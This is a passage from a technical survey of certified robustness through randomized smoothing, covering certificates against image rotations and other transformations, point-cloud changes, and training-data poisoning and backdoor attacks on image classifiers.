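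This reproduces the exact formula for additive transformations with Gaussian noise. In other cases, splitting the gain into two factors can make the certificate smaller than necessary. The program does these calculations once for each transformation and base network. After that, each image requires only a vote, which used 1,000 copies in the experiments.

Korzh and colleagues compared the method with TSS on ImageNet:

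| Change | Range | General Lipschitz | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 69% | 68% |
| Blur | 1 to 4 | 59% | 59% |
| Contrast and brightness | 0.6 to 1.4 times; ±0.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Translation | ±56 pixels each way | 49% | 28% |
| Brightness and translation | ±0.2; ±56 pixels | 46% | 2% |

The large gains are all for translation, and differences in training or noise may explain part of them. In its own experiments, TSS had certified 50.0% for shifts of up to 100 pixels, a larger range than ±56 pixels in each direction, which allows shifts of at most 79 pixels. A third method in the comparison, GSmooth from 2022, certified 45% for translation and matched the 62% for contrast and brightness. On CIFAR-10, TSS was still slightly ahead for blur, with 75.4% against 74.2%.

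The numerical method also made it possible to certify new combinations. It certified 62% of images for gamma correction with contrast, but only 9% for contrast with translation. Korzh and colleagues attribute such low figures to too much smoothing, which often leaves the correct class with less than half the vote.

These certificates are also less rigorous than those from a formula. The stated failure probability of 0.001 accounts for sampling errors in the vote count, but not in the calculated curves p and g. Korzh and colleagues find that the curves stabilise as the number of samples grows, but their certification rule leaves no margin for errors in them.

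*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) also uses realistic image changes in the vote, but without relying on this kind of proof. It replaces pixel noise with synthesized views of radar images, and reports consistently higher accuracy under attack than ordinary randomized smoothing with the same number of classifier runs. This result is evidence only about the attacks in the experiment. The theorem for resolvable transformations would apply only if the attack were a change of view and two synthesized changes in a row equalled a single change.

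## Rotation, scaling and other changes that need interpolation

Rotating a digital photograph by 15° and then by another 15° gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30°. After a rotation, most pixels of the new image correspond to points between the pixels of the old one, so their colours have to be estimated. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. This blurs the picture a little each time, so two rotations blur it more than one.

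Shifting a row of pixels by half a pixel twice gives a different result from shifting it by a full pixel once. Moving the row 0 0 1 0 0 half a pixel to the right gives 0 0 ½ ½ 0, because each new value is the average of two old ones. Moving it another half pixel gives 0 0 ¼ ½ ¼, whereas a single full-pixel shift gives 0 0 0 1 0. The difference between these results is the interpolation error, which here has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.61.

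Two rotations of a pixel image don't combine exactly into one, as two blurs or two brightness changes do, because each rotation requires interpolation. The randomly rotated copies of an attacked image have been interpolated twice, and those of the clean image only once. A base classifier could in principle detect the extra blur and return a different label whenever it is present. So even a unanimous vote over random rotations can't certify anything by itself.

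Such a vote can still work well in practice. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, attacked an ImageNet network with the most damaging of 100 random rotations within ±30°. The attack reduced the network's accuracy from 76% to 56%, but a vote over 1,000 randomly rotated copies of each attacked image classified 76% of the images correctly. An attack designed against the vote might do more damage, and ruling that out requires a proof that accounts for the interpolation error.

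### Covering the range with pixel certificates

TSS, the method of Li and colleagues, returns to Gaussian pixel noise. An image rotated by 10.1° differs from the same image rotated by 10° only by small pixel changes. If the ℓ2 norm of these changes is small enough, an ordinary ℓ2 certificate for the image at 10° also covers the image at 10.1°.

Li and colleagues call a transformation differentially resolvable if a resolvable transformation can turn the image it produces at one setting into the image it produces at any other. Adding a pattern of pixel changes is a resolvable transformation that can turn any image into any other of the same size. Rotation and scaling therefore qualify, as does any transformation whose output pixel values change continuously with its setting.

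To certify an image against every rotation between −30° and 30°, the program takes four steps:

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles across the interval.
2. Rotate the clean image by each angle and certify the result against ℓ2 pixel changes. All the rotated images must get the same label. Call the smallest certified radius R.
3. Compute a limit M on the pixel distance between the image at any angle in the interval and the image at the nearest chosen angle.
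4. Certify the whole interval if M is below R.

With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99% at every chosen angle, R is 1.16. If the vote at a single angle is 60%, R falls to 0.13 for the entire interval. Choosing more angles reduces M, but each one requires another round of voting.

The proof accounts for interpolation error because it compares the interpolated images themselves. Testing hundreds of angles doesn't raise the risk of a false certificate above the failure probability of a single test. If the true radius at one angle is too small, the program certifies the interval only if that angle passes its test by mistake.

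### Checking the angles in between

Computing M is the hard part because the interval contains infinitely many angles. Li and colleagues use two levels of sampling, which they call stratified sampling. The program places a second, much finer set of angles between each pair of neighbouring angles from step 1. It rotates the image by each of these finer angles and measures the pixel distances without running the network.

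Let g(α) be the squared pixel distance between the image at angle α and the image at one of the two neighbouring angles from step 1. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for g, meaning a limit on how fast g can change per unit of angle. Between two fine angles a distance h apart, g can't exceed the average of its values at those two angles by more than L·h. The program computes this limit for both neighbours, keeps the smaller one, and takes the largest result over the whole interval:

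M² = max over all fine steps of min( average of g for the left neighbour, average of g for the right neighbour ) + L·h.

Under rotation, a pixel at distance d from the centre of the image moves along an arc whose length is d times the angle. Its contribution to L is the product of 2d, the largest colour contrast between adjacent pixels along the arc, and the largest colour value there. Images with strong contrast far from the centre therefore need finer steps.

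Li and colleagues give running times for CIFAR-10 with 556 angles and 200 fine angles in each gap between them. Over a 60° range, the 556 angles would be about 0.11° apart and the fine ones about 0.0005° apart. Certifying the network at every fine angle would take roughly 200 times as many votes, whereas computing M took less than two seconds per image on average. M doesn't depend on the network, so the program can reuse it to certify other models on the same images.

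Pixels that enter the frame during a rotation would change colour abruptly. The program avoids this by blackening everything outside the largest centred circle, so the classifier gets no image content from the corners.

M describes images before the program rounds their colour values to save them as a file, so rounding needs a separate allowance. For an ImageNet picture, rounding the values inside the circle typically moves the image by about 0.4 and at most by about 0.67. A defender who accepts image files should therefore require R to exceed M by at least 0.67. Li and colleagues have a version of the certificate that allows for an attacker who rotates the image imprecisely, but their experiments allow only 0.05.

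### What the rotation certificate costs

In 2021, TSS certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images for rotations within ±30°. Accuracy without an attack was 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for an undefended network. The pixel noise causes most of the trade-off, as the results of Li and colleagues at three noise levels suggest:

| Noise σ | Rotation ±30°, certified | Accuracy without attack | Scaling ±30%, certified | Accuracy without attack |
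|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | 55.6% | 7.2% | 58.8% |
| 0.50 | 30.4% | 46.2% | 26.4% | 50.8% |
| 1.00 | 20.0% | 32.2% | 17.4% | 33.8% |

Certifying one ImageNet image took about 200 to 2,000 seconds, while Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for an ordinary ℓ2 certificate. The program already saves time by ending sampling at an angle as soon as its radius is clearly above M, and by rejecting an image at the first angle that fails.

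The defence gave little or no practical advantage against these attacks. When Li and colleagues searched for damaging rotations, the undefended network kept 37.0% accuracy and the smoothed classifier 37.8%. For scaling, the undefended network did better, with 49.8% against the smoothed classifier's 36.4%. The defence's benefit is its proof, which also covers angles and scales that the search didn't try.

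The comparison changes when the attacker can also alter the brightness by up to 20%. Rotation and brightness changes together reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 21.2%. Under the same attack, the smoothed classifier's accuracy was 36.8%, and its certified accuracy was 26.8%.

### Absorbing the error with a second vote

Fischer and colleagues keep the random rotations and add pixel noise inside them. Suppose E is an upper limit on the interpolation error, the pixel distance between an image rotated twice and the same image rotated once by the total angle. The method then uses two nested votes:

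1. The outer vote rotates the received image by many random angles, drawn from a Gaussian distribution.
2. For each rotated copy, an inner vote adds Gaussian pixel noise many times and returns a label that is certified up to an ℓ2 distance of E.

Because the interpolation error is at most E in length, the inner vote gives the same label whether the copy was interpolated once or twice. Rotations therefore combine exactly for the outer vote, and the usual formula gives a certified radius in degrees. If the error exceeds E for a share ρ of the random angles, the proof subtracts ρ from the winner's vote and adds it to the runner-up's.

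The inner vote has to be almost unanimous. In one ImageNet experiment, E was 1.35 and the pixel noise had σ = 0.55, so each inner vote needed a majority of about 99.3%. Fischer and colleagues reduce the interpolation error by masking the edges of each image and blurring it slightly before classifying it. Their estimates of E include rounding error.

Nesting also multiplies the number of network runs. On ImageNet, 50 rotations with 2,500 noisy copies each required 125,000 runs per image, which took about 100 seconds. On CIFAR-10, a more precise version used 200 rotations with 15,000 copies each, or three million runs. Using only 50 rotations limits the certified radius. For angle noise with a standard deviation of 30°, the confidence bound caps the radius at about 37° even if all 50 rotations agree.

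### Certifying one image or a whole collection

A pixel certificate for an attacked image also covers the original if the attack was smaller than the certified radius. But a certificate for rotations of an attacked image doesn't cover the original, because rotating the image back by the same angle doesn't restore the original pixels.

Fischer and colleagues therefore distinguish guarantees for an individual image from guarantees over a distribution of images. For an individual guarantee, the program has to bound the interpolation error without access to the original image. Each pixel of the received image is a weighted average of four original pixels, so its value restricts what those four can be. The program combines these restrictions for all the angles the attacker may have used, which gives a lower and upper limit for every original pixel. It then calculates the largest error that any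 original within those limits could produce.

When an attacker rotated MNIST digits by up to 10°, Fischer and colleagues certified that 81% had the same label as the original. For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, they certified 59%. The reconstructed pixel ranges can be wide, which raises E and weakens the certificate. Fischer and colleagues list this loss of precision as a limitation.

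A distributional guarantee avoids the reconstruction. One version estimates E from sample images, then uses a further sample to measure the share of images for which the limit holds. With E = 1.35, the limit held for at least 99% of ImageNet images, and the method certified 6% of images at 30°. Lowering E to 0.95 raised the certified share to 12%, but the limit then held for only 75% of images. On Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version with ten classes, the method certified 50% with E = 1.35. These figures correct for a software bug that affected the results in the original conference paper.

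The user can't tell whether a particular photograph is among the 99%, so its label remains unproven. The 99% figure also holds only for images drawn at random from the same source. An attacker who can choose the photograph might pick one with fine, high-contrast texture, where the interpolation error is likely to be largest.

In another version, the program calculates E separately for each clean test image. This gives tighter limits and a certified accuracy that should carry over to new images of the same kind. However, a new image that may already be rotated gets only a prediction, without a certificate. Fischer and colleagues place Li and colleagues' method in the same category.

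On ImageNet, checking all possible attack angles took too much computation, so Fischer and colleagues tested ten random angles for each calculation of the error. Formally, these certificates therefore hold only against an attacker who picks angles at random.

### Training a network to imitate the transformation

Zoom blur, defocus blur and pixelation are harder to analyse than rotation. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a surrogate network to imitate each of these transformations and derive the certificate from its structure:

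transformed image = H( F₁(θ) + F₂(x) ).

F₁ encodes the setting θ, F₂ encodes the image x, and H turns their sum into an image. The defender adds one kind of noise to θ, with standard deviation σ₁, and another to the sum inside the network, with standard deviation σ₂. The noise on θ handles the part of the transformation that combines exactly, and the internal noise covers the remainder. When F₁ is linear, the radius is

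R = Φ⁻¹(p_A) / M*, where M* = √( 1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂² ),

and D is the largest mismatch between the way the setting changes the encoded image and the way F₁ represents it. If D is zero, the formula gives the usual radius σ₁Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 0.1 and a 99% vote, a mismatch of 0.2 lowers the radius from 0.58 to 0.52.

This radius applies to the surrogate's imitation of the transformation, so Hao and colleagues prove that the radius for the real transformation is at least R(1 − Aε), where ε is an upper bound on the surrogate's error and A depends on the surrogate's derivatives. Their reported results include this correction. The corrected radius is guaranteed only if ε bounds the error for every image and setting in the threat model, which a low measured error on a sample of images would not establish.

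On CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues certified 45.3% of images for pixelation, 44.6% for zoom blur, 39.7% for rotational blur and 25.0% for defocus blur. None of the methods they compared with theirs could certify these changes. The accuracy they measured under attack was close to the certified figures, at 49.2% for pixelation and 25.5% for defocus blur. For rotation and scaling, where TSS can analyse the real transformation directly, their surrogate did slightly worse than TSS.

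### Adding displacements before interpolating

DeformRS (2021) describes a geometric change as a field of displacements, with two numbers per pixel that specify where to read its colour. The defender adds Gaussian noise to this field or to a few parameters that generate it, such as an angle. Displacements add exactly, so the usual proof gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A), in units of displacement or of the parameters.

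This certificate applies to an idealized attack, in which the attacker's and defender's displacements are added together and the original image is then interpolated only once. In contrast, an attacker who submits an image file has already interpolated the image, and the defender's random displacement interpolates it again. To cover that file, the proof would also need a bound on the interpolation error.

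The same issue arises in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which studies watermarks, hidden messages that identify an image's owner. The paper treats the watermark check as a classifier with two answers, match and no match. It smooths this classifier over affine transformations, which include rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, by adding Gaussian noise to six coefficients. The answer is then supposed to be stable as long as the attacker's six coefficients have an ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the coefficients describe displacements, then with σ = 0.1 and a 99% vote, this would cover rotations of up to about 9.4°.

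The theorem doesn't account for interpolation error. It also requires the attacker's and defender's coefficients to add, which those of affine changes generally don't do when one change follows another. For example, enlarging an image by 10% twice makes it 21% larger rather than 20%. The stated radius therefore applies when the coefficients are added before a single interpolation. Extending it to saved images would require a further proof.

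Zhang and colleagues also found that training a watermark to survive such changes can make it easier to forge, because the difference between the marked and unmarked images reveals more of the hidden message. An attacker with one marked image and access to the embedding service can recover an n-bit message with fewer than 2n requests. A stability certificate doesn't protect against forgery, because a forged image that passes the check can also be certified as stable.

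### Comparing the certificates

The published results use different ranges and guarantees, so a higher percentage doesn't always mean a better method:

| Method | Transformation | Data set | Range | Certified accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Rotation | ImageNet | ±30° | 30.4% | All angles, starting from a clean image |
| Li and colleagues | Rotation | CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 63.6% | All angles, starting from a clean image |
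| Li and colleagues | Rotation | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 70.6% | All angles, starting from a clean image |
| Li and colleagues | Scaling | CIFAR-10 | ±30% | 58.8% | All scales, starting from a clean image |
| Fischer and colleagues | Rotation | ImageNet | ±30° | 16% | Random angles, starting from a clean image |
| Fischer and colleagues | Rotation | CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 25% | All angles, for at least 99% of images |
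| Fischer and colleagues | Rotation | MNIST | ±10° | 81% of attacked images | Individual, starting from the attacked image |
| Hao and colleagues | Rotation | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 65.6% | All angles, if the surrogate's error limit holds |
| Hao and colleagues | Scaling | CIFAR-10 | ±30% | 54.3% | All scales, if the surrogate's error limit holds |
| Hao and colleagues | Zoom blur | CIFAR-10 | Setting up to 0.5 | 44.6% | All settings, if the surrogate's error limit holds |

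TSS has the strongest results in the table for rotation and scaling of clean images, and it needs no surrogate. DeepG, a deterministic verifier from 2019, certified 62.5% on CIFAR-10 at ±10°, close to TSS, but only 10.6% at ±30°. Applications that must certify images that may already be rotated need the individual guarantee of Fischer and colleagues, although its results are much narrower.

All of these certificates cover rotation or scaling of a stored image by software. A tilted camera records the scene again instead of interpolating a stored image, so the pixels, lighting and borders differ. A certificate for software rotation covers the new photograph only if it is close enough to one of the certified images.

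### Point clouds have no grid

Laser scanners on vehicles record a point cloud, a list of three-dimensional coordinates for points on the surrounding surfaces. Rotating a point cloud means calculating new coordinates for each point. The new points don't have to lie on a grid, so there is no interpolation error.

Two rotations of a point cloud about the same axis combine exactly, apart from negligible rounding, so the defender can rotate the cloud by random Gaussian angles and use the usual formula directly. With a standard deviation of 10° and 99% of the votes for one class, the certificate covers rotations of up to 23° about that axis. The certificate also works for a cloud that an attacker may already have rotated, because rotating it back restores the original.

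Twisting an object around its vertical axis turns each point by an angle proportional to its height. The height doesn't change, so two twists in a row are also equivalent to a single twist with their angles added.

Other changes are harder even without a grid. The result of rotating an object about different axes depends on the order of the rotations, so their angles don't simply add. Tapering an object multiplies its width at height z by 1 + az. Two tapers with settings a and b multiply the width by 1 + (a + b)z + abz², which no single taper can match because of the last term. A defender could handle such changes as TSS handles image rotation, by certifying many settings against small coordinate changes and limiting the distance between them. Two methods from 2022, TPC and 3DeformRS, extend transformation smoothing to point clouds.

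A certificate for a rotated point cloud doesn't cover every scan of a rotated object. If a car turns by 20°, the scanner hits different points on its surface, and some parts disappear from view while others appear. The theorem covers only the same points in new positions, so the missing and added points need a different certificate, such as one against deletions and insertions.

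## Noise in training against flipped labels and altered examples

Anyone who reports legitimate emails as spam can corrupt a spam filter that learns from users' reports. The attacker doesn't alter the email that the filter later misclassifies, so adding noise to that email gives no guarantee against the attack. The defender has to add noise to the training data instead.

The proof still applies if the vote is over the whole process of training a model and classifying one test input, as Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed. The defender makes many random versions of the training set, trains a model on each, and returns the models' majority label for the test input. P is now the distribution of noisy versions of the clean training set, and Q is the distribution of noisy versions of the attacked one. Training many models takes a lot of computation, but the same models can vote on every test input.

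The resulting certificate is pointwise, meaning it guarantees that a particular test input would have received the same label after any allowed change to the training data. Earlier guarantees against poisoning mostly limited the loss of average accuracy, so an attacker could still target a single test input. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that pointwise guarantees suit decisions such as loans and parole, where each person needs to know that their own result is safe.

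### Random label flips

With two classes, the training labels are a list of zeros and ones, so the arithmetic of random bit flips applies directly. The defender flips each label with probability q, and the attacker has changed r labels. From the KL divergence, Rosenfeld and colleagues derive a simple condition for the prediction to stand:

r ≤ −ln( 4p_A(1 − p_A) ) / ( 2(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q) ).

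At q = 0.1 and a vote of 99.99%, the simple formula certifies two flips and the exact Neyman–Pearson calculation certifies three. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the exact calculation generally certifies about twice as many flips as the simple formula.

These numbers are too small to be much use. Sampling can't raise them far, and each vote would require training a model.

### A classifier that needs no retraining

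Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing a very simple model. A fixed feature extractor turns each training input into a short list of numbers, and a least-squares fit predicts the label from them. The predicted value for a test input is then a weighted sum of the training labels,

w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ,

and the classifier returns class 1 if the sum is at least one half. The weights depend on the features of the training inputs and the test input, but not on the labels. A random flip therefore changes one term of a sum, and nobody has to train a new model.

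The sum also makes sampling unnecessary. The Chernoff inequality limits the probability that a sum of independent random terms is far from its average, and this puts an upper bound on the losing class's share of the vote. The certificate therefore holds with certainty, and it can use votes much closer to unanimous than any sample could establish.

The experiment on Dogfish, which has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish from ImageNet, depends entirely on this. Rosenfeld and colleagues flipped each label with probability q = 0.0001, so about 84% of the random label sets contain no flips at all. The chance that the noise turns 23 particular labels into the attacker's versions is 0.0001²³, or 10⁻⁹². To certify a prediction against 23 flips, the losing class's share of the vote must be even smaller.

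With this setting, the classifier was correct and certified against 23 label flips on 81.3% of test images. A fairly crude attack with at most 23 flips could change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions. Certified accuracy stayed above 50% until the attacker could flip more than four times as many labels, over 5% of the training set. The baseline is 50% because a classifier that always answers "dog" has that certified accuracy against any attack.

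On CIFAR-10, half of the test images were certified against 175 flips, and certified accuracy stayed above the 10% of random guessing up to 427 flips, a little under 1% of the 50,000 training labels. Ordinary accuracy was 94.5% for telling the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. On IMDB movie reviews it was about 79%, and changing q from 0.01 to 0.1 barely affected it.

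The proof requires weights that don't depend on the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore took their features from other data or learned them without labels. However, they set the strength of a penalty on large coefficients partly by how well the fit matched the received labels, so flipped labels can change that strength and therefore the weights. Fixing the penalty's strength in advance would remove this dependence.

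The theorem doesn't support their suggestion that the method also defends against altered training images. They reason that altering an image so that it no longer matches its label is much like flipping the label. But the proof holds all n weights fixed, and altering one training image changes the features and therefore all the weights. Certifying against altered images requires adding noise to the images.

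### Gaussian noise on every training image

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) trains many models, each after adding fresh Gaussian noise to the features of every training example. The method was designed to defend against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and gives them a chosen label, so that the model returns that label for any image containing the pattern.

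A training set of n images with d values each is one long list of n × d numbers, and the usual Gaussian proof applies to that list. If δᵢ is the change to training image i, the prediction stands when

√( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖² ) < (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

The limit applies to all the changes combined, and the attacker can divide it among any number of images. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is 0.641. If each altered image changes by an ℓ2 distance of 0.1, then r altered images have a combined change of 0.1√r, so the certificate covers up to 41 altered images. It also covers 1,000 images that change by 0.02 each.

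The defender has only the received training set, which may already contain the attack. This does no harm, just as it does no harm when the test image that receives Gaussian noise may already have been altered.

Weber and colleagues also derive a certificate for uniform noise, which does much worse here. Suppose the attacker raises one colour value by 0.1 in each of r images. With uniform noise of the same variance, each change removes 5.8% of the remaining overlap between P and Q. At the same 90% vote, the certificate covers changes to only eight images. Changes to different images add up much faster under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise, where the certificate depends on the sum of their squares.

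### Paying for the trigger

The budget of 41 images does not include the trigger, the pattern that the attacker adds to the test image. The certificate above guarantees that a model trained on the poisoned data gives the test image, with the trigger in it, the same label as a model trained on clean images would. That label will still be wrong if the trigger alone would fool the cleanly trained model.

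A stronger guarantee is that the test image with the trigger, after poisoned training, gets the same label as the clean test image after clean training. The general theorem in *RAB* allows this if the defender also adds independent noise to the test image. The test image then becomes one more entry in the long list, and the trigger draws on the same budget. With σ = 0.5 for all images and a vote of 90%, the budget works out as follows:

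| ℓ2 length of the trigger | Budget left for training images | Images covered at 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.641 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 0.633 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 0.566 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.401 | 16 |

A trigger of length 0.641 or more uses up the whole budget. The noise on the test image may also lower the vote, which would shrink that budget.

Neither version covers changed labels. A backdoor attack normally relabels the images it alters, but the certificate compares two training sets with the same labels, including the false ones. It shows that the pattern did not change the prediction, but the false labels may have. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the method is still vulnerable to label flipping and leave a defence against both kinds of change to future work.

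### What the experiments with RAB certified

Weber and colleagues trained 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. At a failure probability of 0.001, the certified radius cannot exceed 2.46σ with 1,000 models or 1.83σ with 200, even if all the models vote for the same class. The models started from pretrained weights, and the training that the certificate covers used only 0.1% of the training images for MNIST (60 images) and CIFAR-10 (50 images), and 1% for ImageNette.

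These are the results for a one-pixel trigger of length 0.1. The last two columns count only test images on which the attack had fooled an ordinary network:

| Data set | Accuracy without attack, ordinary network | Accuracy without attack, RAB | RAB under attack | RAB certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

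Under the same attack, an existing defence that removes suspicious training images did better than RAB on MNIST (64.3%) and worse on CIFAR-10 (31.4%), but it offers no guarantee.

Models trained on noisy images classify clean ones poorly, so the program also adds noise to each test image. It derives this noise from a hash, or fingerprint, of each trained model's file, which makes the noise a fixed part of that model. On ImageNette, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%. But because the noise is not independent of training, it gives no certified protection against a trigger. The stronger guarantee in the table of budgets would need fresh random noise.

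Weber and colleagues say that to certify a prediction, a defender must know upper limits on the size of the trigger and the number of poisoned examples. The defender must also control the training, so the method can't certify the predictions of a model that someone else has trained.

### Nearest neighbours without sampling

A program can calculate the vote exactly for a nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier trains only by storing the training examples, and it returns the most common label among the K examples closest to the test input.

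Gaussian noise on a training example makes its distance from the test input random, with a known distribution. The noise is independent across examples, so the distances are too. For K = 1, the probability that a given example is the nearest is the sum, over all possible distances, of the chance that it lies at that distance multiplied by the chances that each of the others lies further away. Adding these probabilities for all examples of one class gives that class's share of the vote.

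Weber and colleagues round the distances to a fixed number of levels to make the sum finite, and extend the method to larger K by counting the possible combinations of labels among the K nearest examples. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of training examples for K = 1 and to its square for larger K. With K = 3 and 200 levels, certifying one input took about 2.5 seconds. This was two to three times faster than the sampled networks on MNIST and six to seven times faster on CIFAR-10. Because there is no sampling error, a nearly unanimous vote can give a large radius.

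The method works well only where plain distances are informative. On Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 numbers each, it certified 33% to 42% of the inputs on which the attack had worked, and accuracy without an attack was 98.4%. On raw MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, it certified less than 2%.

### Denoising the training images

*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) addresses attacks in which the attacker makes invisible changes to a few correctly labelled training images so that the trained model misclassifies one chosen test image. Gaussian noise on images suits this attack because the attacker changes only the images, and the certificate does not cover changes to labels.

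Training on heavily noisy images lowers accuracy, so they clean the images first, much as other defenders do with noisy test images. For each model, the program takes three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every training image.
2. Remove the noise in one step with an existing diffusion model.
3. Train a classifier on the cleaned images and record its label for the test image.

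Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models this way. Training took 15 seconds per model on a graphics card, or about 1.7 days in total. Accuracy without an attack ranged from 92% down to 58%, depending on the noise. The certified radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and applies to the combined change to all the images.

Denoising leaves the certificate valid, as it does for test images, but the diffusion model must be trained on data the attacker couldn't tamper with. The printed certification procedure mistakenly trains only as many models in the second batch as in the first, but computes the confidence bound for the larger number intended for the second. Followed literally, it would abstain more often than necessary, but its certificates would still be valid.

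Warm-starting, a shortcut for recovering accuracy, is a more serious problem. Hong and colleagues either start from a pretrained model or first train for a few epochs on the tampered data. They argue that neither option changes the training process, so the guarantee still holds. This is true of a model pretrained on clean data, but not if the early epochs use the tampered images without noise, because those images then affect the final model through its starting weights, which the noise doesn't cover. The starting weights could differ between the clean and attacked training sets in every run, so P and Q need not overlap, and even 10,000 unanimous votes would give no guarantee. Adding noise to the images in the early epochs as well would repair the proof.

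The stated guarantee is also broader than the proof, which covers only the majority label over many noisy training runs. As stated, a model trained on any poisoned data set within the limit will, with high probability, give the test image the same label as a model trained on the clean one. In the proof, that probability refers to errors in counting the votes. If p_A is 90%, one model in ten disagrees with the majority even without an attack. Hong and colleagues report that a single training run is often enough in practice, but the certificate does not cover a single run.

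The defence still works well in practice. The Bullseye Polytope attack, run with full knowledge of the pretrained network, succeeded every time against ordinary fine-tuning and 4% of the time after denoising with σ = 0.1. Accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. Across seven attacks, including those on models trained from scratch, the defence cut the success rate to between 0% and 16%.

The certificates are too small to explain this success. With 10,000 unanimous votes and σ = 1, the radius is about 3.2. If an attacker alters 500 images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, by equal amounts, the certificate covers a change of at most 0.14 to each. Raising every colour value in an image by one step out of 255 would be a larger change. The measured protection therefore comes mostly from how denoising affects these attacks, and Hong and colleagues call for stronger attacks to test it.

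### Noise in the training updates

All these image certificates fail if an attacker replaces a single training image with a completely different one. Turning a black CIFAR-10 image white is a change of length 55, far larger than any of the radii above. Differentially private training can cover such a change because it limits any one example's influence on the model.

DP-SGD, the standard form of differentially private training, differs from ordinary training in that it limits each example's influence and adds noise. At each step, the program calculates how each example in a random batch would adjust the model's weights. It shortens any adjustment that exceeds a fixed length, adds the adjustments together, then adds Gaussian noise to the total. A corrupted example can shift the total by no more than the fixed length, whatever its image and label contain. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020),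 in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, give this limited influence as the reason that private training resists poisoning. They add that an attacker can exploit privacy measures to hide manipulated data from checks.

In 2019, Ma, Zhu and Hsu used privacy to limit how far poisoning could lower a model's overall accuracy. According to Rose and Oprea, Liu, Cullen and colleagues extended this to individual predictions in 2023 and better analyzed the effect of changing several examples together. Saxena and colleagues, in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, found that the 2023 analysis failed to account for R corrupted examples in the same batch shifting the total by R times the fixed length. They corrected the analysis for comparison, and their own certificate, which uses the full privacy profile, improves on the corrected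 version.

The new analysis tracks the number of corrupted examples in each batch. If the attacker has removed r examples and each example enters a batch with probability γ, the number missing from a batch is random and usually zero. P and Q for one training step are therefore mixtures of bell curves centred at 0, 1, 2 and so on, in units of the fixed length. Privacy software combines these mixtures over thousands of steps, repeating the calculation for each of the R + 1 ways to split R changes into additions and removals.

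At the noise levels in their experiments, Saxena and colleagues observed that each step behaves almost like ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/γ. Over T steps, this gives a rule of thumb for the number of additions and removals that a vote can withstand:

R ≈ Φ⁻¹(p_A) · σ / (γ√T).

The CIFAR-10 models used σ = 3, batches of about 128 from 50,000 images, and eight passes through the data, or about 3,125 steps. With these settings, a 90% vote certifies a prediction against about 26 added or removed examples. Replacing an example counts as one removal and one addition, so the same vote covers about 13 replacements. Training for longer weakens the certificate because every step reveals a little more about the data. Taking four times as many steps halves the number of examples covered, unless the extra training raises the vote.

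At the same 90% vote, RAB with σ = 0.5 certifies against tiny changes to 1,000 images but not against a large change to even one. Private training certifies against any change to about 13 images, including false labels, but gives no guarantee if the attacker alters 1,000, however slightly. Weber and colleagues combined the two by using a private network as RAB's base classifier, but found no significant gain in certified accuracy. Saxena and colleagues add noise to both the images and the updates, which lets them certify against an attacker who may change at most R training images by a limited amount each.

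They also cover triggers by adding independent noise to the test image. As in RAB, the trigger counts against the same budget as the training changes. By the rule of thumb, a trigger of length 0.25 with test noise of 0.5 reduces the number of additions or removals from 26 to about 24.

These certificates still require many training runs, because the vote is taken across models trained with different random noise, and a single private model isn't certified. Saxena and colleagues also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which the certificate assumes to be clean. An attacker who poisoned ImageNet could influence every model in the vote without using any of the budget.

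## Training on subsets against inserted, replaced and backdoored examples

Differentially private training limits how much a corrupted example can change a model. A defender can also train many models, each on a small subset of the training data, and return their majority label. This applies ablation to the training set, hiding whole examples instead of pixels. If the attacker has altered only a few examples, most subsets contain none of them, and the models trained on those subsets are unaffected. The certificate requires no noise and holds however much the attacker changed each example, so it covers false labels and complete replacements.

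### Random bags

Bagging is an old method of improving accuracy by training models on random samples of the data and taking a vote among their predictions. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that bagging also gives a certificate. Each model trains on a bag of k examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n training examples.

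If the attacker has replaced r examples, the share of bags that contain at least one of them is

m = 1 − (1 − r/n)^k.

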